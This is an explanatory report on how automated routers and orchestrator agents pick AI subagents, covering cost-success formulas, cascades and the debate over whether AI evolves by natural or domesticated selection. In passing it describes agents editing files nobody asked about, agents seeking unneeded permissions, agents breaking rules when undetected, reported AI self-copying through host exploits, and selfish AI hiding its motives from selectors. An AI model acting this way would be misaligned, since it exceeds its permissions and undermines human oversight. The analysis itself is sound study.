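# What automated model routers and orchestrator agents select for when they choose AI subagents

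## How routers and orchestrator agents choose, and what a bounded goal is

In automated model selection, software decides which AI model does a piece of work. For example, a company that sells a coding assistant may have access to a dozen language models that differ in price, speed and skill, and a program picks one for each request or each step of a long job. That program is usually a router or an orchestrator. A *router* assigns a request, or one step of a task, to one model. An *orchestrator* is a language model that splits a task, hands the parts to other models or to tools, and combines what they return. *Selector* means either one where the difference does not matter. The *candidate pool* is the set of models, tools or subagents a selector can choose from.

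Developers built routers mainly to save money. IBM Research's *An air traffic controller for LLMs* cites an estimate that routing can cut the cost of running models by up to 85 percent, because small models can handle many of the requests that would otherwise go to large ones. Agents have made this motive stronger because they call models more often. Shivam points out in *AI agents are changing how companies choose* that a chatbot needs one or two model calls per request, while an agent can use dozens on a single task.

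An *agent* here is a model together with a *harness*, the software that manages the model's tools, context and permissions. The model only produces text. The harness carries out any tool calls in that text, feeds the results back to the model and determines when to stop. A *subagent* is an agent that does part of a task for an orchestrator, with its own instructions and tools. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) separates the harness, which runs this loop, from the "scaffolding" of prompts and tool descriptions. It acknowledges that many products use "harness" for everything except the model, and this report uses the term in that broad sense.

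### A coding task under a router, a cascade and an orchestrator

For example, a web application exports customer records in pages of a hundred, and a user reports that the last page is missing whenever the number of records is an exact multiple of a hundred. The assistant has to find the bug in the project's files, fix it and leave the tests passing. The candidates are a small, cheap model and a large, expensive one.

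The simplest routers choose a model once, at the start. According to Moslem and Kelleher (2026), in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, such a router can use the text of the request and, in some systems, data about the candidates such as cost, latency and specialization. Many routers also learn from records of which models answered earlier queries correctly. IRT-Router, one of the systems in their survey, uses a method from educational testing. It estimates each model's ability and each query's difficulty, uses these to calculate the probability of a correct answer, and weighs that probability against the model's cost.

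The report of the export bug is two sentences long and describes one symptom, so the router probably classifies the task as easy and sends it to the small model. The router has no access to the code, where eleven other functions may depend on the same paging routine. If it chooses the wrong model, this design does not let it choose again.

A *cascade* gives the job to a small model first and passes it to a stronger model if the answer looks inadequate. For example, the small model edits the export function, the harness runs the tests, one test fails, and the large model takes over. The switch is based on the small model's failure, which is information no router could have had at the start. *Task-to-Model Optimization for Enterprise LLM Coding Assistants* (2026) recommends cascades for work that is easy to check, because nobody then has to predict how difficult it will be.

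The signal for switching models can be as crude as a timeout. Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, ran 36 downloadable models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from public software projects. From the recorded runs they simulated a cascade that began with GLM-4.7-Flash, a model of 30 billion parameters, and moved to the 355-billion-parameter GLM-4.7 when the small model failed or ran out of time. The large model started again from the original files. This cascade kept the large model's success rate and cut processor time by 16.4 percent. A simulated router that knew each task's difficulty beforehand, from human estimates of how long an experienced engineer would need, cut processor time by 17.9 percent. Elapsed time was therefore nearly as useful as difficulty labels, which a deployed router would have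 to guess. The result comes from one pair of models and one run per task, and users wait longer whenever both models attempt a task.

A selector can learn more from error messages than from elapsed time. In *CodeRescue*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a selector that acts after a cheap model's code has failed. It receives the problem statement, the verdict (wrong answer, timeout, compile error) and the error trace, but not the failed code. It can ask the cheap model to repair its work or start over with a new plan, or it can escalate to the strong model. With GPT-5.4-nano as the cheap model and GPT-5.4 as the strong one, one setting of the selector solved more of the failed problems than always escalating did, at 35 percent of the cost. If the error trace pointed to a single line of the export function, the selector might well choose a cheap repair.

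An orchestrator is a model that reads the bug report and divides the work, giving the planning to one subagent, the editing to another and the review to a third. It may run each subagent on a different model. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, supports this arrangement. According to its manual, *Create custom subagents*, Claude compares the task with each subagent's short description and delegates when one fits. Each subagent also has a longer system prompt, which holds its standing instructions, and the file that defines it may name a model and list the permitted tools. A sample reviewer in the manual can read and search files but has no tool for editing them.

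The orchestrator has far more information about the job than a router starts with, because it can use the conversation so far and whatever earlier subagents returned. It may have little information about the candidates. Anthropic explains in a later edition of the manual that a subagent's system prompt loads only when that subagent runs. An instruction such as "stop once the listed tests pass" therefore doesn't ordinarily affect which subagent the orchestrator chooses, unless someone has also put it in the description. The orchestrator can also name a model each time it starts a subagent, and by default that choice overrides the one in the subagent's file.

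Real systems mix these designs. *Agentic Routing* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) proposes a router that sits inside an agent's harness and picks a model afresh at every step. The router bases each choice on the state of the harness: the tools used so far, recent errors, the results of checks, and how full the context is. In the export task, such a router might use the large model to understand the paging routine, the small one to type the correction, and the large one again if a test fails. An orchestrator would still decide which subagent acts next and when the work is done, because the router only chooses the model for the next call.

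### What makes a goal bounded

Prices, past scores, error traces and descriptions mostly concern how well a candidate works, what it costs and which jobs it suits, not whether its goal has an end. An agent is *goal-bounded* if its goal is limited in amount, scope or time, so that the agent can fully achieve it and then has no reason to continue.

A goal can be limited in amount, scope or time. "Get the twelve failing tests to pass" is limited in amount, unlike "make the code as reliable as possible". "Remove the unused functions in this file" is limited in scope, unlike "remove unused functions wherever there are any". "Keep the server running until six this evening" is limited in time, unlike "keep the server running". A goal can also be limited in one respect but not another. An agent told to collect as many customer records as it can by six has a reason to stop at six, but before then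 no number of records is enough.

Human preferences show the same contrast. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough oxygen do not stockpile canisters of it. This example comes from *Can the AI be satisfied*, an essay on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the dangers of superhuman AI. The essay also argues that boundedness is fragile. If an AI has many goals and even one can never be fully satisfied, the whole set is open-ended, because the AI can always put more resources into that goal. Even a goal as simple as painting one car red may be open-ended, since the AI can always do a little more to make sure that the car is red.

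That argument concerns a superintelligence with a tangle of preferences, and it is not obvious how much of it applies to an agent that repairs an export function. But its point about certainty also applies to everyday tasks. Suppose a user tells two agents to "fix the bug". The first tries to make the probability that the bug is gone as high as possible. Another round of tests will always raise that probability slightly, but never to 100 percent, so the agent always has some reason to continue. The second aims to be 95 percent sure and can stop when it gets there.

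### Budgets, narrow subtasks and thrift

An *external limit* is a budget, permission or turn cap imposed on an agent from outside. Zhou and colleagues stopped every run after 250 steps or two hours, regardless of the model, and Claude Code's manual lists a `maxTurns` field that caps a subagent's turns. Such a cap works on any agent, whatever its goal. A cap of 250 steps stops an agent that would have polished the export function forever, but it also stops one that is halfway through a finite repair. The cap limits how much the first agent does, but with a larger allowance that agent would keep polishing.

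A narrow instruction does not guarantee a bounded goal. If an orchestrator asks a reviewer only whether the new code handles an empty table, the reviewer may answer and stop, or it may treat the question as a reason to inspect every table in the application. A very large task can still have a bounded goal. Translating two million lines of code from one programming language into another is bounded because the work has a definite end.

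Low resource use doesn't show that an agent's goal is bounded, though it is perhaps the most tempting proxy because selectors already measure it. Among the models under 40 billion parameters that Zhou and colleagues tested, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved the most tasks, but they chose GLM-4.7-Flash as the first stage of their cascade because the Qwen models took many more turns before stopping and so used more processor time. That finding doesn't suggest that the Qwen models had more open-ended goals. They may take smaller steps or recover badly from errors. An agent with a bounded goal can still be wasteful, for example by reading the same file nine times before correcting one line, and an agent with an open-ended goal can use few resources, with good reason, since whatever it saves on one step is available for the next.

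A better test is to look at what an agent does after it has succeeded with budget left. If the tests pass at step 40 of 250 and the agent hands back its work, that is some evidence of a bounded goal, but not proof, because the model may have learned a habit of ending its turn that has little to do with any goal.

### Ways for a trait to enter the choice

A selector can reward, penalize or ignore bounded goals. It rewards them if it gives a candidate with bounded goals more work than it would if those goals were open-ended, and penalizes them if it gives less. How selectors treat bounded goals could matter beyond a single task, because developers tend to keep and extend the systems that get used, a process that can be compared to natural selection.

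The most direct way in is an *explicit term*, a quantity that the selector's formula contains by name. Cost is one in CodeRescue. The selector picks the action *a* with the highest value of

s(a | x) − λ · c(a, x)

where *x* is the information available after the failure, *s* is the selector's score for the action, *c* is the action's cost, and λ is a weight that depends on the budget. Suppose that escalation scores 0.6 and costs 10 units, while a cheap repair scores 0.3 and costs 1. With λ at zero the selector escalates. Once λ exceeds (0.6 − 0.3) / (10 − 1), or about 0.033, it chooses the repair. Other selectors have terms for other things, such as latency. For goal-boundedness to enter in this way, a designer would have to give every candidate a boundedness score and a weight to go with it.

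An *eligibility rule* excludes candidates before any are scored. For example, Claude Code lets an organization keep an allowlist of models. If a subagent's file names a model that the list blocks, Claude Code substitutes a permitted one, regardless of how well the blocked model would have done the job. A company could in principle admit only agents whose goals have an end. As with the explicit term, somebody would have to establish which agents those are, because price lists and standard test scores don't include that information.

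*Indirect selection* does not require such knowledge. In indirect selection, a trait becomes more or less common because it correlates with something the selector rewards. The timeout cascade shows how this can happen. Its rule considers only failure and elapsed time, but it sends many hard tasks to the large model because the small model tends to run over time on them. Goal-boundedness could likewise become more or less common if it correlates with cost or with *measured success* (whatever test, judge or user signal the selector counts as a task done well).

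The direction of the effect is hard to predict. An agent that carries on after it has fixed the export bug uses more tokens, so a selector that counts cost should come to avoid it. But the extra checking may also reveal a second case in which a page goes missing, and then the agent passes tests that a quicker agent fails. *Agentic Routing* observes that a cheap model becomes expensive when its failures cause retries and repairs, so an agent that stops too early can also cost more. Some excess work doesn't affect the success measure. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, SWE-bench Verified counts a solution as correct if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the ones that already passed. An agent that also rewrote half the paging module, unasked, would score the same as one that changed a single line, provided the tests still passed.

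An explicit term should appear in a selector's formula or training reward, and an eligibility rule should appear in a configuration file or written policy. Detecting indirect selection requires an experiment with candidates that match in skill and price but differ in how bounded their goals are.

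## Whether it matters that an AI system does the choosing

If selectors give some AI systems more work than others, and developers build on the systems that get the work, the population of AI systems may drift in a direction that nobody chose. Hendrycks (2023) made a broad argument of this kind in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He mostly considered choices made by companies and armies, and he predicted that competition among them would favour AI agents that deceive people, seek power and have weak moral constraints.

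Hendrycks sums up these traits as "selfishness", meaning behaviour that helps a system propagate, often at the expense of others. This behaviour requires no selfish intention. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males. A lioness with young cubs is less ready to mate, so a gene that made males spare all cubs would not last long.

The premises of Hendrycks's argument are that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He accepts that it sometimes produces cooperation, as in ants, but doesn't think AI development offers the right conditions for that.

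### Why natural selection might apply to AI

Hendrycks argues that natural selection can act on AI, using three conditions from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin: the members of a population must vary (variation), later members must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some variants must propagate faster than others (differential fitness). None of these conditions requires genes or living things.

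He expects variation because many AI agents will exist at once and their owners will adapt them to different jobs. An army, a manufacturer and a person who wants an assistant have different needs. A router's candidates already vary, since a router would be pointless if they were all alike.

Retention doesn't require exact copying. A developer can modify an earlier model, use an older model to create training data for a new one, or imitate a rival's product. Even a company that trains a model from scratch usually reuses architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before.

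Hendrycks supports differential fitness with a comparison to ordinary products. Suppliers keep improving products that sell, and competitors imitate them, as they did with TikTok's short clips. His longest example is web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users to browsers such as Google's Chrome, even though Microsoft had used its monopoly to protect it. Chrome's design spread because people used it, and Microsoft's replacement browser, Edge, runs on the same underlying technology. Hendrycks adds that a product can also spread because it only appears useful, which is a problem for any selector whose measure of success is easy to game.

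He argues that selection would favour bad traits because agents with fewer restrictions have more options. Suppose one company's agent must never break the law, while a rival's agent is allowed to break it if nobody is likely to find out or if the fine is smaller than the profit. The rival's agent might obey the law nearly all the time. But it has every option the law-abiding agent has and a few more, so it will generally do better.

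This reasoning applies only partly to bounded goals. A rule against breaking the law prevents an agent from doing a job in certain ways, but a bounded goal only removes its reason to continue once the job is done. An agent that stops once the export bug is gone is at no disadvantage unless the selector also rewards the extra work. A bounded goal is a more serious handicap when the job has no natural end. An agent told to increase sales by 10 percent would probably sell less than one told to increase them as much as possible. Hendrycks expects companies to delegate more of these open-ended jobs. In his story, a company gives its advertising AI detailed descriptions for a year and then, because the results have been good, just tells it to produce a new campaign.

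AI systems also choose other AI systems in that story. Companies give their agents vague, open-ended tasks and may therefore let the agents use company bank accounts, direct other AIs, and hire and fire employees. Once AIs also run the projects that develop new AIs, people have less influence over how the next generation behaves. Hendrycks calls the story speculative and far from certain, and offers it to illustrate how the risk could arise.

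### The domestication reply

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, because dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more offspring than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people wanted such dogs and killed the aggressive ones or kept them from breeding.

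Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks switches between two meanings of "natural selection". He uses a broad meaning, which covers breeding, to argue that natural selection applies to AI. He then predicts its results from a narrower meaning, blind selection that nobody directs. Hendrycks explains in an appendix that he ignores the distinction between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that Lewontin's conditions hold for both kinds of selection, but they think the distinction is decisive for predicting which traits will spread.

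The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a *Darwinian space* makes the distinction more exact. Each evolving population has a position in this abstract space based on how closely it resembles a textbook case of evolution. One dimension is how faithfully offspring copy their parents. Another is how smooth the "fitness landscape" is (roughly, whether small changes in an organism make small differences to its success). A third is how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than on accident. Some populations evolve only in a marginal sense. For example, empires grow at different rates but have no clear moment of reproduction, and most computer viruses copy themselves without mutating.

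AI development differs greatly from textbook cases of natural selection. AI companies borrow ideas from across the industry, so their systems have less clear lines of descent than animals, which inherit their traits from one or two parents. Engineers can also replace a whole design at once, whereas animals mostly change in small steps. Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is that intelligent agents direct the process. Engineers can foresee some effects of a change before they make it, and people decide which of the resulting systems to keep. Boudry and Friederich think the choice of what to keep has the larger effect, because even random variation leads to very different results when an intelligent agent does the selecting.

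Boudry and Friederich judge domestication by who controls reproduction. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Current AI systems are fully domesticated because people decide which ones to develop, approve and release. GPT-5, for example, did not evolve from slightly different copies that GPT-4 made of itself and that competed with other models in the wild. They also expect developers to weed out systems that show signs of selfishness or deceit, which would put those traits at a disadvantage.

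Boudry and Friederich concede that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AIs to kill. They also agree with Hendrycks about AIs that "go feral", which copy themselves without human supervision, as computer viruses do, and compete for computing time and money. Blind selection could then favour the most power-hungry systems, and Boudry and Friederich regard that as a grave danger.

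They are less worried about a selfish AI that understands how people are selecting it and hides its motives. They grant that such an AI would try to, but point out that the objection assumes the selfishness that evolution was supposed to explain. This is a fair answer to a claim about where selfishness comes from, but it doesn't much help someone who has to choose between candidates and can't tell which ones are hiding selfish motives.

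### The 2026 exchange in PNAS

The dispute continued in 2026, when the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI" in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, subtitled *Threats of a new major transition in evolution*. The abstract, excerpted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, describes a trend toward open-ended evolution. Its examples include evolutionary searches for better prompts and models, and agents that reward and deploy themselves. The paper proposes controlling replication and changing selection pressures so that deceptive systems do worse.

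In a *breeder scenario*, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, while in an *ecosystem scenario*, selection arises without human control. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* treats these as equivalent to domestication and going feral. Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, is an example of the ecosystem scenario. Over many generations it has produced parasites and parasites of those parasites, though only inside a sealed computer environment.

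The Darwin Gödel Machine, which improves coding agents by repeated variation and selection, is a harder case. It takes an agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests that version on coding benchmarks. The PNAS paper presents it as a step toward the ecosystem scenario. Boudry disagrees because people chose the benchmarks (SWE-bench and a set of coding challenges called Polyglot) and success on them largely determines which agents have offspring, so the agents don't control their own reproduction.

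Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also find the breeder scenario more dangerous than Boudry and Friederich do. Their reason, given in a figure caption in HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, is that farmers selected animals and plants for traits that didn't affect people's ability to control the organisms' reproduction, while AI developers select for cognitive capacity, which may weaken control as it grows. Boudry answers that chess computers, which people have selected for playing strength for decades, now play far better than any grandmaster and are no harder to control. This shows that a system can become more skilled without becoming harder to control, but a chess program has a narrow goal and a very small set of permitted actions. An agent with access to files, passwords and other agents has neither protection by default.

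Boudry condensed his essay into a PNAS commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*, which argued that the paper overstated how close AI is to a dangerous form of evolution. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in July with *Reply to Boudry*. They say that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their outward behaviour. Tests of behaviour can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure, and a trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes the problem worse. They also cite experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting, or made unauthorized copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. They claim only that these abilities would allow a move to the ecosystem scenario, not that evolution produced them.

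Boudry responded again in *What Does AI Want?*, an essay published outside the journal. He concedes that people will probably have to judge AIs by their outward behaviour, but says that breeders always worked this way, choosing dogs for thousands of years with no knowledge of genetics. The comparison is fair but limited, because those breeders lived with their dogs and watched them all day, whereas a selector may receive only a test result and a bill.

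In their letter *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators can't act on the difference between a breeder and an ecosystem until somebody specifies how to measure it. They propose assessing the risks of the agentic system around a model as well as the model itself. In a system with an orchestrator, that would include the software that decides which agents get work.

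### When the breeder is a program

Boudry and Friederich's optimism depends on a human chooser. Dogs became docile because people noticed which ones bit and chose those that didn't. An automated selector makes thousands of small choices in place of a person. If its inputs don't record a subagent's harmful behavior, or its formula doesn't penalize that behavior, nothing steers the selector away from harmful subagents.

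Suppose two coding agents fix bugs equally well at the same price, but one stops when the tests pass, while the other often goes on to edit configuration files that nobody mentioned. A programmer who worked with both would probably notice the extra edits and stop using the second agent. A router that receives only test results and costs has no reason to prefer either, so it divides the work between them. A year later, both agents may be equally common, although most of the people they worked for would have preferred the first.

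The main reply is that people still select, but indirectly, because somebody chose the router's criteria and can change them. In CodeRescue, for example, a designer decides that cost should count, and the budget determines how much. Boudry similarly defends the Darwin Gödel Machine as a form of breeding, since the software picks the parents by a human standard. With the two coding agents, the company that runs the router could add a penalty for edits outside the request. The rule would apply to every choice the router makes within a day, far faster than a medieval farmer could change a breed. The section on deployed routers covers who can adjust such settings in commercial products.

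This reply shows that routing isn't blind selection in Boudry and Friederich's sense, but it doesn't show that routing favours docile agents or agents with bounded goals. Darwin, whose discussion of breeding Boudry and Friederich use, distinguished "methodical" selection, in which a breeder deliberately works toward a desired type, from "unconscious" selection, in which people favour certain animals and change the breed without intending to. A company that tells its router to find the cheapest model that passes the tests is deliberately selecting for low price and passing the tests. Any other trait that accompanies these is selected unconsciously, in Darwin's sense. The company can correct an unwanted effect only after someone notices it.

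Human control also becomes less direct as selectors become more complex. A person can read a hand-written formula and see exactly what it selects for. People choose the reward and the data for a router trained on past results, but nobody writes the rule it learns. An orchestrator that picks subagents by reading their descriptions may work from an instruction as loose as "delegate when a subagent fits the task", so its selection criteria come mostly from its training. People are responsible for all three kinds of selector, but they might have to run experiments to find out what the orchestrator selects for.

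Boudry and Friederich consider a more extreme version in which advanced AIs plan the evolution of AI according to their own criteria. They say that this wouldn't be blind selection either, because the AIs would have foresight. That may be true, but dog breeders have used the same control over reproduction to produce both docile dogs and aggressive fighting dogs, depending on what they wanted. A chooser's foresight is therefore reassuring only if its aims are acceptable. If AIs were to set the criteria, the question would be what those AIs want rather than whether selection is blind.

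Ordinary routers lack this kind of foresight. They optimize for the current request and don't account for the makeup of next year's models. But most human customers don't think about next year's models either. They buy whatever is cheap and works. The domestication argument already had to explain why a market of short-sighted buyers would favour safe products, so automation is not the only cause of short-sightedness. Automation does, however, remove the buyer's chance to react to something the score leaves out, such as an agent that keeps asking for permissions it doesn't need.

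Automated selection may also make choices more uniform. The PNAS paper objected that many different people select AI systems, which makes AI development look more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry replied that many breeders with different tastes are still breeders, and that their differences should make it harder for one type of AI to take over, much as different owners bred dogs in different directions. That second point assumes that the breeders' tastes differ. If thousands of companies use the same few routers with the same default settings, their separate decisions amount to a few decisions repeated many times. A flaw in a common setting would then skew choices in the same direction at every company that uses it, though a correction would spread just as widely.

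### From a routing choice to the next model

When a router sends a request to a model, it starts another run of an existing model and leaves the weights (the numbers that training produced) unchanged, so routing is more like feeding an animal than breeding it. The candidate models remain domesticated by Boudry and Friederich's test as long as people decide which models to train and release. Routing can influence future models only if its choices affect those decisions, which would happen through several intermediate steps.

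For routing to affect developers, it must first change how much each model is used. This change is directly observable in a router's logs, since a request that goes to one model usually doesn't go to another. The effect on developers may still be small. CodeRescue's selector chose between GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4, both OpenAI models, so its choices could change OpenAI's income but couldn't move a customer to a competitor.

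Use must then bring the developer money or training data. The link to money is observable where a company charges for each token, because more requests mean a larger bill. That link can fail for models that anyone may download. When other people run the GLM models from Zhou and colleagues' cascade on their own machines, the developer may earn nothing. Data is less certain than money in either case, because a record of an agent's work can improve the next model only if the developer receives it and has permission to train on it.

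Money or data must next influence what the developer builds. Hendrycks argues for this link with the examples of TikTok and web browsers. The history of browsers shows that use shaped later designs, but it is only indirect evidence about AI. It is weaker still for traits that customers don't notice, because Internet Explorer's users could see the errors and broken pages that drove them away. A company whose model gains work because it is cheap will try to make the next one cheap too. It has no similar reason to preserve the model's habit of stopping when a task is done, unless it knows that the habit saves money.

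Boudry raises the more basic objection that nothing about a deployed model's future propagation depends on how successfully it deceives anyone. He quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who says that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures", and that whole systems don't face pressure to survive. This usefully corrects the picture of models struggling to survive. But Boudry wrote in an earlier essay that AI laboratories respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining their models and selecting against it in later releases. If so, a model's behaviour in use does affect its successors, through the developer's response. Popularity could affect them in the same way, without the model having any stake in the result.

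The next model must also inherit the trait. Hendrycks's point about the reuse of datasets and training environments makes this plausible for traits that come from training. Boudry and Friederich's point about large redesigns makes it less likely, because a company that changes its training method may unintentionally lose a trait. Even if all these conditions hold, the result depends on which traits accompany low cost and high scores. A later section works through that arithmetic.

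The Darwin Gödel Machine is an observed case of automated selection shaping later agents through a much shorter chain, with no customers or revenue in between. An agent's benchmark score largely determines whether it becomes a parent. However, this selection happens inside a research system and acts on the agents' code. SWE-bench doesn't penalize unrequested edits that break nothing, so its scores give no advantage to agents that stop once the repair is done.

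Subagents could provide another short route. The PNAS paper notes that people can easily copy and modify agent templates, the files that define an agent's instructions and tools. A team may well delete a subagent that its orchestrator never calls and copy one it calls every day. If the subagent's file includes an instruction to stop after a certain amount of work, that bounded goal spreads or disappears with the file, and nobody has to train a new model. This argument is based on how teams probably behave, not on observation, but the route has far fewer steps than the one through revenue, and each step could take days instead of years.

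## What routers are built to maximize

Designers normally specify a quantity for a router to maximize, called its *objective*. Published objectives are good evidence of a router's explicit criteria, because a trait with no term in the formula can affect the choice only indirectly. They are weaker evidence of which candidates get the work, because routers rely on estimates of success that may be wrong.

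### Success against cost

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, compared 21 routing methods and used a formula that combines success with cost. In simpler notation, the utility of sending a query to a model is

U = (1 − λ)p − λc

where *p* is the predicted probability that the model will answer correctly, *c* is the cost of the call on a scale comparable with *p*, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. The router calculates *U* for each candidate and picks the highest. At λ = 0 only success counts, and at λ = 1 only cost does. CodeRescue, the selector that acts after a cheap model's code has failed, uses almost the same formula but doesn't multiply the success score by 1 − λ.

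Suppose model A has p = 0.9 and c = 0.8, while model B has p = 0.7 and c = 0.1. At λ = 0.1, A scores 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.73 and B scores 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.62, so the router picks A. At λ = 0.5, A scores 0.05 and B scores 0.30, so it picks B. The two tie at a λ of about 0.22, where A's advantage in success, 0.2(1 − λ), equals its extra cost, 0.7λ, so whoever sets λ decides which model gets the work by setting it above or below that value.

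The size of λ means little without the units of cost. *LLMRank* (2025) measures cost in dollars per query and tests λ at 0, 1,000 and 100,000. These weights are less extreme than they look because a query often costs a small fraction of a cent. With λ at 1,000, an extra tenth of a cent cancels the full difference between a worthless answer and a perfect one.

Some routers ignore cost. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests routing for performance separately from routing for a balance of performance and cost. The performance test uses 20 small models of about 7 billion parameters each, so the router's job is to find the right specialist. The test that includes cost uses 13 leading models with very different prices. It scores a router by its highest accuracy at any price, and by how much money it can save while remaining at least as accurate as the best single model.

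Such benchmarks influence which routers researchers consider good. If a router gave up a little accuracy to avoid agents that edit unrelated files, it could only look worse on both of Li and colleagues' measures, because neither counts the edits it prevented.

The formula also has no term for a habit of continuing to work after succeeding, so the habit can matter only by changing *p* or *c*.

### Predicting which model will be right

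Lu and colleagues divide most routers into a predictor, which estimates *p* for every candidate, and a selector, which picks one. To train a predictor, developers run all the candidates on a large set of questions (about 300,000 in Lu and colleagues' training data) and label each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The predictor learns to guess these labels from the text of the question, so each router can make its predictions before any candidate starts to answer.

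In this design, the judge is whatever produced the labels. Li and colleagues use a different test for each dataset, and for some datasets the judge is another language model. When the labels are simply right or wrong, a candidate gains nothing by adding to an answer that is already correct.

*Breaking Model Lock-in* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents ZeroRouter, a predictor that also estimates cost and delay. Like IRT-Router, it uses the educational-testing method that compares a model's ability with a question's difficulty. When a new model arrives, ZeroRouter estimates its abilities by testing it on a small set of "anchor" questions, without retraining the whole router.

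ZeroRouter also uses the anchor questions to estimate how long the model's answers will be. It groups the questions by difficulty and records the model's average answer length for each group. To estimate the cost of answering a new question, it multiplies the average length for that difficulty by the model's price per token, then adds the price of the input. To estimate the delay, it multiplies the same length by the time each token takes, then adds the time before the first token.

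A model that writes long answers therefore scores worse on both cost and delay. This is one of the clearest ways a tendency to keep going could count against a candidate. But the router records only length, so it can't distinguish a model that adds unwanted material from one that explains a hard proof properly, except through the effect on accuracy.

ZeroRouter maximizes accuracy minus cost and delay, each weighted. One of its balanced settings weights accuracy at 0.5, cost at 0.3 and delay at 0.2. A developer can also cap the total cost or delay of a batch of queries, or set a minimum average accuracy.

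An older design compares two models directly. In *Hybrid LLM*, Ding, Mallick and colleagues (2024) trained a router to choose between a small model and a large one. They scored both models' answers with BARTScore, an automatic measure of text quality based on the language model BART. The router learned to estimate the probability that the small model's answer would score at least as high as the large model's, and it sent a query to the small model when that probability was above a threshold.

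A query counts as "easy" if the small model does about as well as the large one, even if both do badly. Hardly any queries pass this test when the large model is much stronger, so Ding and colleagues relaxed it to let the small model fall short by a fixed margin. In their experiments, the router cut calls to the large model by up to 40 percent with no drop in quality.

Their measure of cost was the share of queries that went to the small model. They reasoned that a smaller model should save money, energy and time, whichever of these a user cared about. This is sensible for comparing two models of very different sizes, but it counts each call once, whether the answer has fifty words or five thousand. A router with this cost term would not be penalized for choosing a candidate that goes on too long.

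### Copying from similar queries

A *nearest-neighbour router* estimates how well each candidate model will do on a new query from how it did on similar past ones, so it doesn't need a trained predictor. It finds similar queries by converting each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. If the small model answered 15 of the 20 nearest queries correctly and the large one answered 18, the router estimates their chances of answering the new query correctly at 0.75 and 0.9. It can then use these estimates in the same formula as any other router. The method is old and simple, but it does about as well as far more elaborate ones, as a later section explains.

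Moslem and Kelleher describe PORT, a router for services that handle many queries. PORT estimates both performance and cost from similar past queries. It sets its routing weights once, using the first queries it receives, and applies them to the rest under a token budget for each model. The budget limits how many queries a wordy model can get. If two models each have a budget of a million tokens, one that averages 500 tokens per query can take 2,000 queries, while one that averages 2,000 tokens can take only 500.

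### Letting people decide what success is

Many requests, such as one for a wedding toast, have no correct answer, so *RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) used human preferences. Its main data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people submit a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one or declare a tie. The router learned to estimate how likely a strong, expensive model was to beat a weak, cheap one on a given query.

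The 80,000 votes were spread across so many models that any given pair received, on average, less than 0.1 percent of them. Ong and colleagues therefore sorted the models into ten tiers and treated the top two as strong and the third as weak, so that votes between any strong model and any weak one could count. They added about 1,500 multiple-choice questions with known answers, and roughly 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4, which cost about $700 to collect. RouteLLM's measure of success thus combines readers' preferences, GPT-4's preferences and correctness on the multiple-choice questions.

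The router compares the strong model's chance of winning with a threshold, α. If the chance is 0.6 and α is 0.7, the query goes to the weak model. Raising α saves money because fewer queries go to the strong model. Ong and colleagues measured cost by the share of queries sent to the strong model, which, like the measure in Hybrid LLM, ignores the length of individual answers. They reported cutting costs by more than half on some benchmarks without a substantial loss of quality.

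Extra work affects votes differently than it affects scores from an answer key. A reader who asked for one recipe may be pleased or annoyed to get three, and either reaction can change the vote. A router built on votes could therefore favor or penalize a candidate for doing more than the user asked, even if price doesn't matter. But voters see only the text of the answers, so their votes are little help in judging an agent that writes a good summary and then reorganizes a folder without permission.

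Votes can also be a poor guide to quality. Moslem and Kelleher discuss Meta-Router, which treats preference comparisons as plentiful but biased and corrects them with a smaller set of reliable labels. The correction reflects whatever those labels measure, so it would not add behaviour as a criterion unless the labels already measured it.

### Cascades and the threshold for a good enough answer

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) designed FrugalGPT, the best-known early cascade, for the commercial models of the time. Its objective is to get as many correct answers as possible while keeping the average cost per query below a budget. It uses a list of models, a scorer that estimates whether an answer is correct, and a threshold for each model except the last.

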